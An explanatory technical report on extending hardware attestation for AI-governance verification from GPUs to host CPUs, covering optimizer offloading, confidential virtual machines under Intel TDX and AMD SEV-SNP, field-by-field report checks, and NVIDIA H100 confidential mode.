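# Extending hardware attestation from AI accelerators to host CPUs and system memory

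## What does the host processor do in AI training, and why does it matter to a verifier?

In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the software loaded on it. Cloud customers already use it to check that a rented machine runs the program they sent. Researchers in AI governance want to use it so that a company or state that trains large AI models could show a regulator, or a rival under a treaty, which computations its machines performed. Much of this work starts with the AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA or a TPU from Google.

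Each AI accelerator sits in a server beside ordinary processors (CPUs) and their system memory, which together make up the host. The host loads the training data, issues the accelerator's commands and can do part of the training arithmetic itself. When only the accelerators attest, a regulator gets no direct evidence of what the host did. Extending attestation to the host is meant to provide that evidence.

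### Inside a GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a typical current machine. It holds eight B300 GPUs, each with 288 GB of its own fast memory, or 2.3 TB in all. Two Intel Xeon 6776P processors run the operating system and use 2 TB of system memory, expandable to 4 TB. The CPUs reach the GPUs over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for devices inside a server, while the GPUs exchange data with each other over NVIDIA's much faster NVLink. Eight network cards link the server to the rest of the cluster, and two more handle storage and management traffic. A baseboard management controller, a small separate computer, lets administrators operate the machine remotely.

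In this server, the eight cluster network cards connect directly to the GPUs, so results can travel from a GPU in one server to a GPU in another without passing through the CPU or system memory. Evidence from a host is also limited to one server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a host CPU can detect its own PCIe and network interfaces but may lack information about the layout of the whole cluster.

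### The host's work during training

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of tokens (fragments of text) and the program scores its predictions. In the backward pass, the GPUs calculate a gradient for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The gradient gives the direction and size of change that would reduce the error. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

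The CPUs read the training data from storage, arrange it in batches and copy it to GPU memory. The training program runs on the CPUs and launches the GPU's work as a series of short programs called kernels. The CPUs also periodically save the model's parameters and the optimizer state to storage as a checkpoint, from which the operator can restart after a failure. Intel (2026), which sells the Xeon, describes the processor's role in the DGX Rubin NVL8, the successor to the B300 server, as orchestration, scheduling, memory management and data movement. The verification literature gives the CPU a similar role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) sketches a treaty inspection scheme in which an operator declares its training code by loading it onto the CPUs.

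The host can also take over part of the training cycle. Offloading means moving part of a computation from the accelerator to another processor, such as the host CPU, and developers do it mostly to save GPU memory. The usual candidate is the optimizer. Many large models train with Adam or a close variant of it. For each parameter $w$ with gradient $g$, Adam keeps two running averages, $m$ and $v$, and updates all three numbers at every step:

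$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The two $\beta$ constants set how quickly the influence of old gradients fades, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula leaves out a small correction that matters only early in training. No parameter's update depends on any other parameter's. *Analysis and Optimized CXL-Attached Memory Allocation for Long-Context LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that this lets a CPU spread the work over many cores.

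The standard scheme is ZeRO-Offload, which Ren and colleagues published in 2021. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes how it works. The CPU keeps the parameters and Adam's averages in system memory. It copies the latest parameters to the GPU at the start of each iteration, and the GPU runs the forward and backward passes. The gradients flow back to system memory during the backward pass, and the CPU then computes the new parameters.

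Some offloading moves only data. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes how Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, can store the optimizer's records in system memory between steps and return them to the GPU, which performs the update. This differs from ZeRO-Offload in a way that matters to a verifier. ZeRO-Offload has the host compute every new weight in normal operation, while Megatron Core's method has it only store the records, though it could still tamper with them.

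CPU updates are practical on present hardware, at least at small scale. In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026), a CPU applied AdamW, a variant of Adam, to the vocabulary portion of a 1-billion-parameter model. The GPU's two passes took 1.37 seconds, the work off the GPU took 0.32 seconds and the transfers took 0.05 seconds. The whole step took 1.43 seconds because the CPU processed the previous step's gradients while the GPU worked on the next ones. The CPU code was deliberately simple, and it could not keep pace in one configuration with a larger model and a smaller batch, where the update alone took 1.4 to 1.7 seconds and the step took 1.6 seconds. *MLP-Offload* (2025) reports tests of optimizer offloading on models with 40 to 280 billion parameters, with some of the data spilling from system memory to solid-state drives.

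### An example with 41 billion parameters

Take a model with 41 billion parameters. Adam's two averages occupy 8 bytes per parameter in the usual 32-bit format, and a 32-bit master copy of the parameters adds 4 more. The host would need to hold

$$41\times10^{9}\times 12\ \text{bytes} = 492\ \text{GB},$$

about a quarter of the standard system memory in a DGX B300. Authors count this differently. *MLP-Offload* puts the optimizer's data at eight times the size of the 16-bit weights, or 16 bytes per parameter, probably because it includes the 32-bit gradients that *10Cache* (2025) also lists. Even then the total is 656 GB and fits comfortably.

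The owner of a B300 server would not need to offload a model of this size. *FlashOptim* (2026) estimates that training with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter, excluding activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass), and the server's eight GPUs have 2.3 TB of memory. Offloading becomes necessary with bigger models or fewer GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, eight B300s run out of memory at about 144 billion parameters. Moving 12 of those bytes to 4 TB of system memory raises the limit to roughly 333 billion. Offloading can therefore more than double the size of model that a fixed set of GPUs can train, which would also interest an operator trying to do more with its declared chips than an inspector expects.

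The arithmetic looks quite different from the memory. Adam's update takes ten or a dozen operations per parameter, so the optimizer step for the whole model needs between 400 and 500 billion operations. For the forward and backward passes, a common estimate is six operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition going forward, and twice as many going back. With a batch of one million tokens, that gives

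$$6\times 41\times10^{9}\times10^{6}\approx 2.5\times10^{17}\ \text{operations}.$$

The optimizer step is about one part in 500,000 of the total. A larger batch makes this share smaller, because the update happens once per batch regardless of its size.

An inspector who counts only the operations on the accelerators would therefore count almost all of the computation. But when the optimizer is offloaded, the GPUs produce only gradients, and the CPU uses them to update the model. A CPU that the inspector cannot check could discard some of those gradients, or mix in others from an undeclared run, without changing the attestation of the GPU's firmware. The inspector probably could not detect an honest offload from the finished model either. *ChunkFT* (2026), which stores its optimizer data on the CPU, observes that offloading changes where data is stored and how it moves, but not the mathematical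 update.

The CPUs could also do this work quickly. For each step they must read and rewrite the 492 GB, read 82 GB of 16-bit gradients and write 82 GB of new 16-bit weights, for a total of a little over 1.1 TB of memory traffic. According to Intel's product brief, each CPU in this family has eight memory channels running at up to 8,000 million transfers a second. At 8 bytes per transfer, two CPUs can move about 1 TB per second, so the update takes a little more than a second at best. The eight GPUs would need almost 14 seconds to process the million tokens, even at their theoretical peak. The gradients and weights must also cross the PCIe link, and encrypting that link adds further delay.

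### How much computing power the host has

Moving the forward and backward passes to the CPU would be far less practical. Intel gives a peak of 1,024 operations per clock cycle for each core in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. The Xeon 6776P has 64 cores, and Intel lists its base clock at 2.3 GHz:

$$1{,}024 \times 64 \times 2.3\times10^{9} \approx 1.5\times10^{14}\ \text{operations per second},$$

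or 0.15 petaflops (a petaflop is $10^{15}$ operations per second). Supermicro's *CPU Information* gives 3.6 GHz as the top speed with all cores active, which sets an upper bound, though heavy matrix arithmetic would probably hold the clock below it.

NVIDIA advertises 36 petaflops for eight B300 GPUs in the same format. That figure applies only with sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and that ordinary training does not use. Without sparsity, the advertised figure falls by half to 18 petaflops, or 2.25 per GPU.

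| Chip | Peak BF16 throughput, without sparsity | Multiple of the CPU's base figure |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6776P at 2.3 GHz | 0.15 petaflops | 1 |
| Xeon 6776P at 3.6 GHz | 0.24 petaflops | 1.6 |
| B300 GPU | 2.25 petaflops | 15 |
| Rubin GPU (preliminary) | 4 petaflops | 27 |

At the base clock, the two CPUs in a B300 server have 1.7 percent of the matrix throughput of its eight GPUs. NVIDIA uses the same two CPUs in the DGX Rubin NVL8, where their share falls below 1 percent. Still, the host CPUs of 10,000 B300 servers have a combined theoretical throughput equal to that of about 1,300 B300 GPUs. They would achieve less in practice, because their memory is far slower and they would have to set aside their normal work. Hidden training on host CPUs alone looks like a minor concern compared with the hosts' control over what the GPUs do.

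### What attestation adds

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use "prover" for the party that tries to show that it complies with an agreement and "verifier" for the party that examines the evidence. The prover might be an AI company or a state, and the verifier a regulator, an auditor or another state.

Suppose a developer promises to run only version 7 of a training program, which a regulator has reviewed. When the server loads the program, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of it, called the measurement. This short string would be completely different if a single character of the program changed. The processor signs the measurement with a private key that stays inside the chip, where the developer cannot read it. The signature also covers a random number that the regulator has just sent, so the developer cannot reuse an old answer.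 The regulator then checks the signature on this attestation report against a certificate from the chip's maker and compares the measurement with the hash of version 7.

Attestation depends on the key inside the chip and the small amount of code that first uses it, which engineers call the root of trust. An attacker who extracts the key can sign any measurement. Even a genuine report shows only that this chip loaded version 7 of the program. The developer could still feed the program forbidden data, or run version 8 on another server.

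The governance boundary is the set of processors and memory whose activity the verifier can check against the agreed rules. If only the GPUs have attestation, the boundary is at the PCIe link and excludes the CPU that sends them work.

### The unlogged instruction

Baker and colleagues describe how a prover could exploit this. Their design relies on workload certificates, which are signed records of the code, data and model a computation used. A prover could build a cluster that mixes chips that follow the certificate protocol with chips that do not, and the non-compliant chips could exchange data without recording it. A CPU outside the protocol could also send unlogged commands to a compliant GPU. Even though the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, it would execute the kernels the host sends without any record of them in a certificate.

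They suggest two remedies. Compliant chips could require every other chip in the cluster to present a certificate signed by the verifier. Alternatively, a master CPU could track the identity of each chip in its cluster and write the list into the workload certificate, which would reveal additions and omissions. Encryption or occasional challenges between chips could then confirm that nobody has swapped the hardware after the first check. The second remedy relies on the CPU's records, which are worth little unless the CPU can prove what it runs. The whole design assumes that both CPUs and AI chips have tamper-evident secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software.

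Some proposals would limit cluster size by capping how many accelerators may connect to one another. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator could evade such a cap through the host, by sending data over PCIe to the CPU and from there to other AI chips, though this would be slower.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges the confidential computing mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU to be the most relevant technology of its kind for AI governance, because the protected environment is on the accelerator itself. It gives a lower rating to another technology whose attestation mainly covers the CPU side. The throughput figures support that ranking for rules about the amount of computation, but much less for rules about which model a developer trained, on what data and with what code, because the model, data and code all reach the GPU through the host.

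### Where the proposal came from

*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early use of CPU attestation in AI governance, a demonstration that ran entirely on Intel CPUs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, built it with the startup Mithril Security. In their scenario, a model's owner leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. The model sits in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the computer. The borrower cannot copy the weights, and the owner receives reliable usage figures and can turn the model off. The developers said the prototype was not necessarily ready to deploy, because CPUs were slow for the task and some hardware attacks had not yet been addressed.

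*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes verification software on the CPUs that manage the accelerators as the most straightforward route for third parties, and cites work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, hardware keys from both the CPU and the GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and a session key then signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. Petrie and Aarne thought this might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide. Between states, they saw it as an interim measure while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware.

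Trust is one of three gaps between the proposal and a working inspection. If the host attests, a verifier must also trust its maker, keys and firmware. Baker and colleagues raise serious doubts about the security features of AI chips, citing cases in which lone researchers with small budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. They explicitly extend those doubts to the CPUs in the same cluster. A state that distrusts one foreign chip designer may therefore gain little from a second designer's signature.

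Joint protection can also slow training, because it has to cover the data that passes between CPU and GPU. Offloaded training relies heavily on that path. In the 41-billion-parameter example, every step sends 82 GB of gradients to the host and 82 GB of weights back. The operators whose hosts most need checking may therefore see the largest slowdowns.

The last is deployment. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's early-access version covered a single server. Host processors have since gained some of the missing features. Intel's June 2025 brief for the Xeon family in the B300 server lists Trust Domain Extensions, which isolate a virtual machine from the server's operator, and an extension that encrypts traffic to attached devices. A frontier training run would need such features switched on and working together across thousands of servers.

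## How does a confidential virtual machine prove what a CPU is running?

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor runs virtual machines on a physical server and gives each one memory, processor time and access to devices. The hypervisor can normally read and change anything in their memory. An operator who controls the hypervisor could let a virtual machine load an approved training program, then alter the program in memory without leaving a trace for a regulator to find.

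In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the memory, detects tampering by the hypervisor, and signs a record of the software that the machine started with. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), specified in Intel (2026), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP).

Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) shields selected parts of an application in enclaves, while TDX and SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine and so leave more code to trust (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). Early SGX offered little protected memory and required purpose-built software (Gloria Z, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026). A training host uses hundreds of gigabytes of memory and runs standard Linux programs, so a CVM suits it much better, although a verifier then has to examine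 an entire operating system. On many Intel servers, an SGX enclave still signs the TDX evidence.

### Who the processor keeps out

A hostile hypervisor can read and write all of an ordinary virtual machine's memory, choose which physical memory backs each address, inject interrupts, pause or copy the machine, and control its disks and network cards, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). AMD designed the technology to withstand a hypervisor that does all of this. SEV-SNP also protects against the server's own operating system, its management tools, other virtual machines, and employees with administrator access.

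Intel's white paper on TDX describes a similar goal of letting customers exclude the cloud's firmware, software, devices and operators from the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the attestation to be reliable. The processor, its maker's firmware and all the software inside the CVM remain in that base.

Both companies had cloud customers in mind, who usually write the software themselves and worry about the company that runs the server. In an inspection, the prover may both write the software and run the server, so the regulator has to examine the software as well as confirm that it is running. SEV-SNP also relies on whoever holds the running machine not to attack the chip with laboratory equipment, as Asad and colleagues explain. A cloud customer can often trust a large provider not to do this, but a treaty inspector would have to trust the prover.

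The operator can also switch a CVM off. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) explains that availability is not among TDX's security objectives, because the hypervisor can always deny a CVM the resources it needs. SEV-SNP has the same limit. An inspection agreement would therefore need to count a missing report as a failed check.

### Encrypting the memory

Both designs place the encryption engine in the memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with the memory chips. Data is readable inside the processor and its caches, and the engine encrypts it on the way out, using a separate key for each CVM.

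AMD chips contain a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor, that generates the key and loads it into the memory controller. Every memory access carries a number that identifies the virtual machine it came from, and the controller uses that number to select the key. The hypervisor runs on the main cores and cannot read the key, whatever its privileges. The older Milan generation uses 128-bit keys, while Genoa and later chips support 256-bit keys.

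Intel does much of this work in software. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the TDX module, a program signed by Intel that runs on the ordinary cores in a special processor mode. The module occupies a reserved range of memory that the hypervisor cannot access. The hypervisor assigns each CVM a key number, but the module directs the hardware to install the key, and the hypervisor never has access to it. The processor also blocks software outside the special mode from using key numbers reserved for CVMs.

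The processor's registers need protection too, since they hold the address of the next instruction. When a CVM pauses, the processor or the TDX module saves their contents to encrypted memory, so the hypervisor cannot redirect the program while it is stopped.

### Deciding who owns each page

Encryption does not stop every form of tampering. The hypervisor manages memory in pages, usually 4 KB each, and for an ordinary virtual machine it controls the table that maps each address to a physical page. Even if it cannot read a page, it could swap in a different one, restore an old copy, map two addresses to one page, or overwrite a page with garbage. AMD's earlier SEV and SEV-ES designs had no defense against these attacks.

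SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every physical page. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, what address it should appear at, and whether that machine has accepted it. On a server with 2 TB of memory, the table takes up about 8 GB.

Suppose the approved software in a CVM keeps a log at address A, on physical page X, and the operator wants it to read page Y instead. The hypervisor assigns Y to the CVM at address A, but the instruction that does this always clears the mark that shows the CVM has accepted the page. The hypervisor then redirects A to Y. When the CVM next reads A, the processor looks up the entry for Y, finds no mark, and raises an error inside the CVM instead of returning data. The CVM should then shut down.

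This last step depends on the CVM's own operating system. Asad and colleagues stress that it must never accept the same address twice, because the hypervisor could then switch that address between two pages at will. Because the prover may have chosen or modified the operating system, the regulator has to check how it handles this error before relying on SEV-SNP's memory protection.

TDX uses a separate set of page tables for a CVM's private memory. The processor encrypts these tables with the CVM's key, and only the TDX module can edit them, so the hypervisor has to request each change from the module. The module also keeps a hidden table that records the owner of each physical page. If the hypervisor adds a page after launch, the CVM must accept it before it can use the page.

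An AMD processor blocks the hypervisor from overwriting a CVM's page. According to Intel's April 2026 paper on memory protection, Intel's hardware allows the write but marks the affected data as no longer belonging to a CVM. When the CVM next reads that data, the processor returns a fixed pattern and an error. On both systems, the operator can destroy a CVM's data but cannot use the hypervisor to replace it unnoticed.

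### Why old data can come back

These defenses hold against software. Someone who attaches equipment to the wires between the processor and the memory chips can get around some of them. Intel's paper sets out what TDX protects in its two modes:

| Protection | Against software | Against physical attack, logical integrity mode | Against physical attack, cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
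| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back | Yes | No | No |

In logical integrity mode, the processor relies on encryption and ownership marks. Cryptographic integrity mode adds a code to each 64-byte line of memory. The processor calculates this code from the encrypted data, its address, its ownership mark and a secret key. The code has 28 bits (some passages of the paper give 29), so a random alteration has about one chance in 270 million of passing the check.

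However, checking the code does not detect old data. An attacker can copy a line along with its code and later put both back, and the processor will accept the line because the code is still valid for it. SEV-SNP has the same gap. Asad and colleagues say it guarantees that the CVM either reads the value it last wrote or gets an error, but they also place attacks on the memory bus outside the design's scope and note that researchers have demonstrated practical ones.

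To detect old data, the processor would need a record of each line's latest version that no attacker could roll back. A B300 server's 2 TB of memory has about 31 billion lines. With an 8-byte version counter for each line, the record would take up 250 GB, far too much to store inside a processor. Designers usually keep the counters in ordinary memory and protect them with a tree of hashes, storing only the top of the tree on the chip. With eight branches at each level, a tree for 2 TB would have about 12 levels, and in the worst case a single read could require a dozen more. The first SGX processors used this kind of tree, which helps explain why they could protect only about 128 MB.

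The description of the integrity code in Intel's paper suggests why TDX leaves this protection out, though the paper does not directly explain the choice. Intel stores the code in bits that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors. This requires no additional memory or bandwidth, but it makes the memory somewhat less reliable. A tree would need more memory and bandwidth. In offloaded training, memory speed already limits the CPU's update, so the tree's additional reads would slow it further.

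The partial secrecy comes from a similar compromise. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches the wires for long enough can learn to recognize repeated values. This is a serious problem for a cloud customer with secrets, but less of one for a regulator, because the prover often already knows the data. The bigger concern in an inspection is that a prover with the right equipment could restore an earlier copy of a log or of the model's weights without changing the CVM's attestation report.

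### Measuring the software at launch

Before a CVM starts, the hypervisor loads its first pages into memory. The AMD Secure Processor or the TDX module hashes them as they arrive. In simplified form, SEV-SNP updates a running hash $D$ with each page:

$$D_{k+1} = \text{SHA384}\big(D_k,\ \text{SHA384}(\text{page}_k),\ a_k,\ t_k,\ p_k\big)$$

Here $a_k$ is the page's address, $t_k$ its type and $p_k$ its access permissions, and SHA384 is a standard 384-bit hash function. Each value is computed using the one before it. The final value, called the launch measurement, therefore depends on the pages' addresses and order as well as their contents.

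The TDX module builds its launch measurement, called MRTD, in a similar way. One operation adds a page's address to the hash, and another adds its contents, 256 bytes at a time. The second is optional because a CVM will wipe some pages before using them. An operator could not use this option to add code undetected, since skipping the operation changes the final hash.

The two measurements usually cover different amounts of software. One common way of starting Linux on SEV-SNP includes the virtual firmware (which starts the operating system), the Linux kernel, its startup files and its settings in the launch measurement. According to Intel's specification, the first pages of a TDX machine typically contain only the virtual firmware and some blank memory, and most of the code loads later. A correct MRTD alone therefore provides very little information about the training program.

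### Recording what loads later

TDX records this later software in four runtime measurement registers. They start at zero, and the software in the CVM can add to them but cannot overwrite them. Adding a hash $x$ to a register $R$ has this effect:

$$R \leftarrow \text{SHA384}(R \,\|\, x)$$

The symbol $\|$ means the module joins the two strings before hashing them. Each piece of software is supposed to add the hash of the next piece before starting it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in cloud CVMs, notes that the first register typically holds data about the virtual firmware.

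Suppose one register covers the kernel, with hash $k$, and version 7 of the training program, with hash $p$. It should end at

$$\text{SHA384}\big(\text{SHA384}(0 \,\|\, k) \,\|\, p\big).$$

If the operator starts another tool between the two and the kernel records it, the final value will differ. Nothing the operator adds afterwards can restore the expected value.

The weakness is that the software inside the CVM controls what is recorded. If the kernel lets an administrator start a program without hashing it first, the register does not change. A regulator can rely on the later entries only after examining the software that made them.

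SEV-SNP has no runtime registers of this kind, but a CVM can get a similar result in several ways. The kernel can measure a single hash that covers the whole file system, then check each disk block against it as the block loads. Another option is a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that stores boot measurements in ordinary computers. It can run in a protected layer of the CVM that the CVM's kernel cannot modify, and the launch measurement covers the code in that layer.

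The CVM can also list the software it has loaded and put the list's hash in its report. This is simpler but weaker than using a TDX register, because the CVM could present a different list the next time.

Some other fields look like measurements but contain values the operator chose. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes two TDX fields, MROWNER and MROWNERCONFIG, as hashes that represent the owner's identity and configuration, and lists them alongside MRTD. According to Intel's specification, the hypervisor sets both when it creates the CVM. The processor's signature on them shows only that the operator supplied those values.

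### From a random number to a signed report

The regulator starts each check by sending a fresh random number. The CVM creates a new key pair for an encrypted connection, then hashes the random number together with the public key. It puts this hash in the report's field for data supplied by the CVM, which is 64 bytes long on SEV-SNP. A correct hash shows that the report is new and that the regulator's connection ends inside the CVM that the report describes.

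On AMD chips, the Secure Processor signs the report directly with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from secrets in the chip and the versions of its firmware. Each chip therefore has its own key, and the key changes when the firmware does. An intermediate AMD key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to store their own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.

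Cloud providers can use a different AMD key that does not identify the individual chip. It gives a customer the same assurance that the hardware is genuine, but a regulator who wants to match reports to an inventory of servers should insist on the VCEK.

Intel's process has an extra stage. The TDX module first produces a report with an authentication code that only the same CPU can check. An SGX enclave on that server, called the quoting enclave, has the CPU verify the code and then signs the report's contents with its own key to produce a quote. A second enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key with a key that Intel has certified. The May 2026 edition of Intel's specification also describes newer platforms on which a dedicated CVM can replace the quoting enclave, and a security engine in the processor certifies the CVM's key.

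Reports also include firmware versions, because a genuine chip with faulty firmware can give false assurance. In 2026, for example, Intel disclosed a flaw in the TDX module that could let a privileged attacker obtain information or gain further access, and issued firmware updates to fix it. A regulator would then raise the minimum version it accepts.

An SEV-SNP report has four version fields: the firmware running now, the firmware running when the CVM started, the oldest version the machine will still accept, and the version used to derive the signing key. After an update, this last version can temporarily be older than the running one because AMD needs time to issue new certificates. A TDX report includes the security version of the CPU and the security versions of the TDX module when the CVM started and now.

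### Checking a report field by field

Suppose the developer who promised to run only version 7 of a training program now uses a B300 server with Intel CPUs. The regulator has reviewed the virtual firmware, the kernel and the program, built all three from source code, and calculated the expected measurements. The developer's copies must match these builds exactly. Asad and colleagues warn that even a different timestamp inside a file changes the measurement.

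The regulator sends its random number. The server returns a quote, the certificates, the connection's public key, and a list of the hashes that the CVM added to its registers. The regulator then makes the following checks:

| Check | TDX field | SEV-SNP field | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certificates lead to the maker's root key, and none has been revoked | Certificates in the quote | VCEK and AMD certificates | The report may not come from a genuine CPU, or the maker has withdrawn the key |
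| The signature matches the contents | Quote signature | SIGNATURE | Someone altered the report, or a different key signed it |
| The hash of the random number and public key is correct | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA | The report is old, or it describes a different CVM from the one on the connection |
| The firmware is recent enough | CPUSVN and TEE_TCB_SVN | REPORTED_TCB and LAUNCH_TCB | A known flaw may allow the operator to bypass the protections |
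| Debugging is off | ATTRIBUTES | POLICY | The operator may be able to read and change the CVM's memory |
| The launch measurement is correct | MRTD | MEASUREMENT | The CVM started with different software, such as modified virtual firmware |
| The record of later software is correct | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Virtual TPM or hash of a software list | The CVM loaded a different program, an extra one, or the right ones in the wrong order |

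Suppose the certificates, signature and random number are all correct, but the regulator requires version 9 of the TDX module because version 8 had a serious flaw. The quote shows that the CVM started on version 8 and now runs on version 9. This means the developer installed the fix while the CVM was running, which Intel allows. But someone could have used the flaw to alter the CVM before the update. The regulator should ask the developer to restart the CVM on the new version and send another quote.

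The new quote has the right versions, debugging is off, and MRTD is correct, but one of the runtime registers has an unexpected value. The regulator repeats the register's calculation from zero, using the developer's list of hashes. If the result does not match the register, the list is false or incomplete. If it does match, the regulator can compare each entry with the approved software to find the one that differs.

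Suppose the regulator finds an unknown hash between those of the kernel and the training program. The regulator can't tell from the hash what the file contains, so the developer has to hand the file over. It might be a harmless driver update or a tool for changing the training program in memory. Until the regulator has examined the file and confirmed that it produces the same hash, the quote shows only that the CVM loaded an unapproved file.

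With TDX, the regulator must also check SERVTD_HASH, a hash that a quote can include of any service machines attached to the CVM. Service machines are other CVMs with access to some of its internal settings. The only type Intel currently supports moves a running CVM from one server to another. The hypervisor can attach one without approval from the CVM. If the hash is unexpected, the regulator must also examine the service machine's software, and the CVM may be moved to another server.

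On SEV-SNP, the regulator should check the privilege level at which the software requested the report. If the developer uses a virtual TPM, evidence about it should come from the protected layer at the most privileged level. A request from a lower level may have come from the CVM's ordinary kernel, which an attacker could have compromised.

A regulator who oversees many developers would have to maintain a long list of approved measurements. SEV-SNP offers a way to shorten it. Before a CVM launches, someone can sign a statement of its expected measurement and settings. The Secure Processor stops the launch if they do not match. If they do match, the report includes a hash of the signer's key. A regulator that signs the statement for every approved version can then check each report for the hash of its own key. The operator could still start a CVM without a signed statement, but the report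 would not contain that hash.

### After the CVM starts

A report describes the software that a CVM loaded, but an attacker who exploits a bug in that software can take control without changing any measurement. Asad and colleagues therefore caution that a measurement is evidence of a program's identity but does not show how the program behaves. Frequent reports help only a little, because on SEV-SNP the launch measurement stays the same for as long as the CVM runs, and on TDX the registers change only when software in the CVM adds to them.

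In an inspection, the attacker could be the developer that owns the machine, and it may not need to exploit a bug. If the approved software lets administrators log in and run commands, the developer can change the training program while it runs. A CVM for inspections would need to leave out remote login, debugging tools and any way of loading unrecorded code. A regulator can check for these when it reviews the software, but developers would lose many of the tools they normally use to fix a failed training run.

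The training data also arrives after launch, from disks and networks that the hypervisor controls, and neither launch measurement covers it. To guard against forbidden data, the approved program would have to hash each file and either compare the hash with a list the regulator has accepted or add it to a register so the regulator can check it later.

Data leaving the CVM creates a similar problem. By default, devices cannot access a CVM's private memory, so the CVM copies data for them into shared pages that the hypervisor can read and change. The software has to encrypt any of this data that needs protection. Newer processors and devices support extensions that address this, called TDX Connect on Intel and Trusted I/O on AMD. With Trusted I/O, a device proves its identity to the CVM and can then access the private memory directly.

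## How are a CPU and its GPUs attested together?

A CVM protects the processor and the memory it encrypts. A GPU has to compute on readable data, so the CVM must give it the program, weights and training batches in readable form. In an ordinary server, the operator can access and change the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe. The operator could let an approved training program start, send the regulator a correct TDX quote, and then overwrite the model's weights on the GPU.

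Putting an ordinary GPU into a CVM does not solve this. According to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, *TDX Confidential VM with non-CC GPU*, an older GPU such as the A100 can run inside a TDX machine, but TDX then protects only the data on the CPU.

NVIDIA's H100 introduced a confidential mode that isolates the GPU's memory, encrypts its link to the CPU and lets it sign a report about its own firmware. NVIDIA has published few details of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls from the closed ones and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100 attached to a CVM on AMD processors. The confidential mode cannot work without a CVM, because the driver inside the CVM sets up the GPU and holds its encryption keys.

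### From a key in the chip to measured firmware

NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on each GPU during manufacture. A chain of certificates connects this key to NVIDIA's root key, much as AMD's certificates do for the VCEK.

When the GPU starts, several small security processors on the chip boot in sequence, and each piece of firmware needs a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM supplies two of the firmware images from the host by placing them in memory that the operator can reach. The GPU copies them and checks their signatures. The operator could corrupt an image, but then the GPU would not run it.

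The GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and firmware measurements, so different firmware produces a different key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

### Closing off the GPU's memory

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region that the host cannot read or write. A firewall on the PCIe interface also hides most of the control registers. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16 MB register window, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.9 percent of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 1,042 fields, or 0.02 percent, still did. NVIDIA does not document what those fields control, so the researchers could not tell whether they were all harmless.

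The GPU's computing cores can use the protected region, but once they do, the hardware stops them from accessing memory outside it. Data leaves through copy engines, which encrypt it.

*C8s* (2026), which describes a system for managing clusters of confidential machines, misleadingly calls this an extension of memory encryption to the GPU. The data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted. To protect it, NVIDIA relies on the memory chips being inside the GPU's package, where an attacker would probably have to damage the chip to reach the wires.

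### An encrypted session with the driver

The driver and the GPU next agree on a shared secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware devices. They derive all their other keys from this secret. An H100 uses 44 keys: six for the processor that manages the GPU, six for a security processor called SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines. Traffic to and from the GPU uses separate keys. Each channel has a counter that changes with every message, so the operator cannot record an encrypted message and send it again later.

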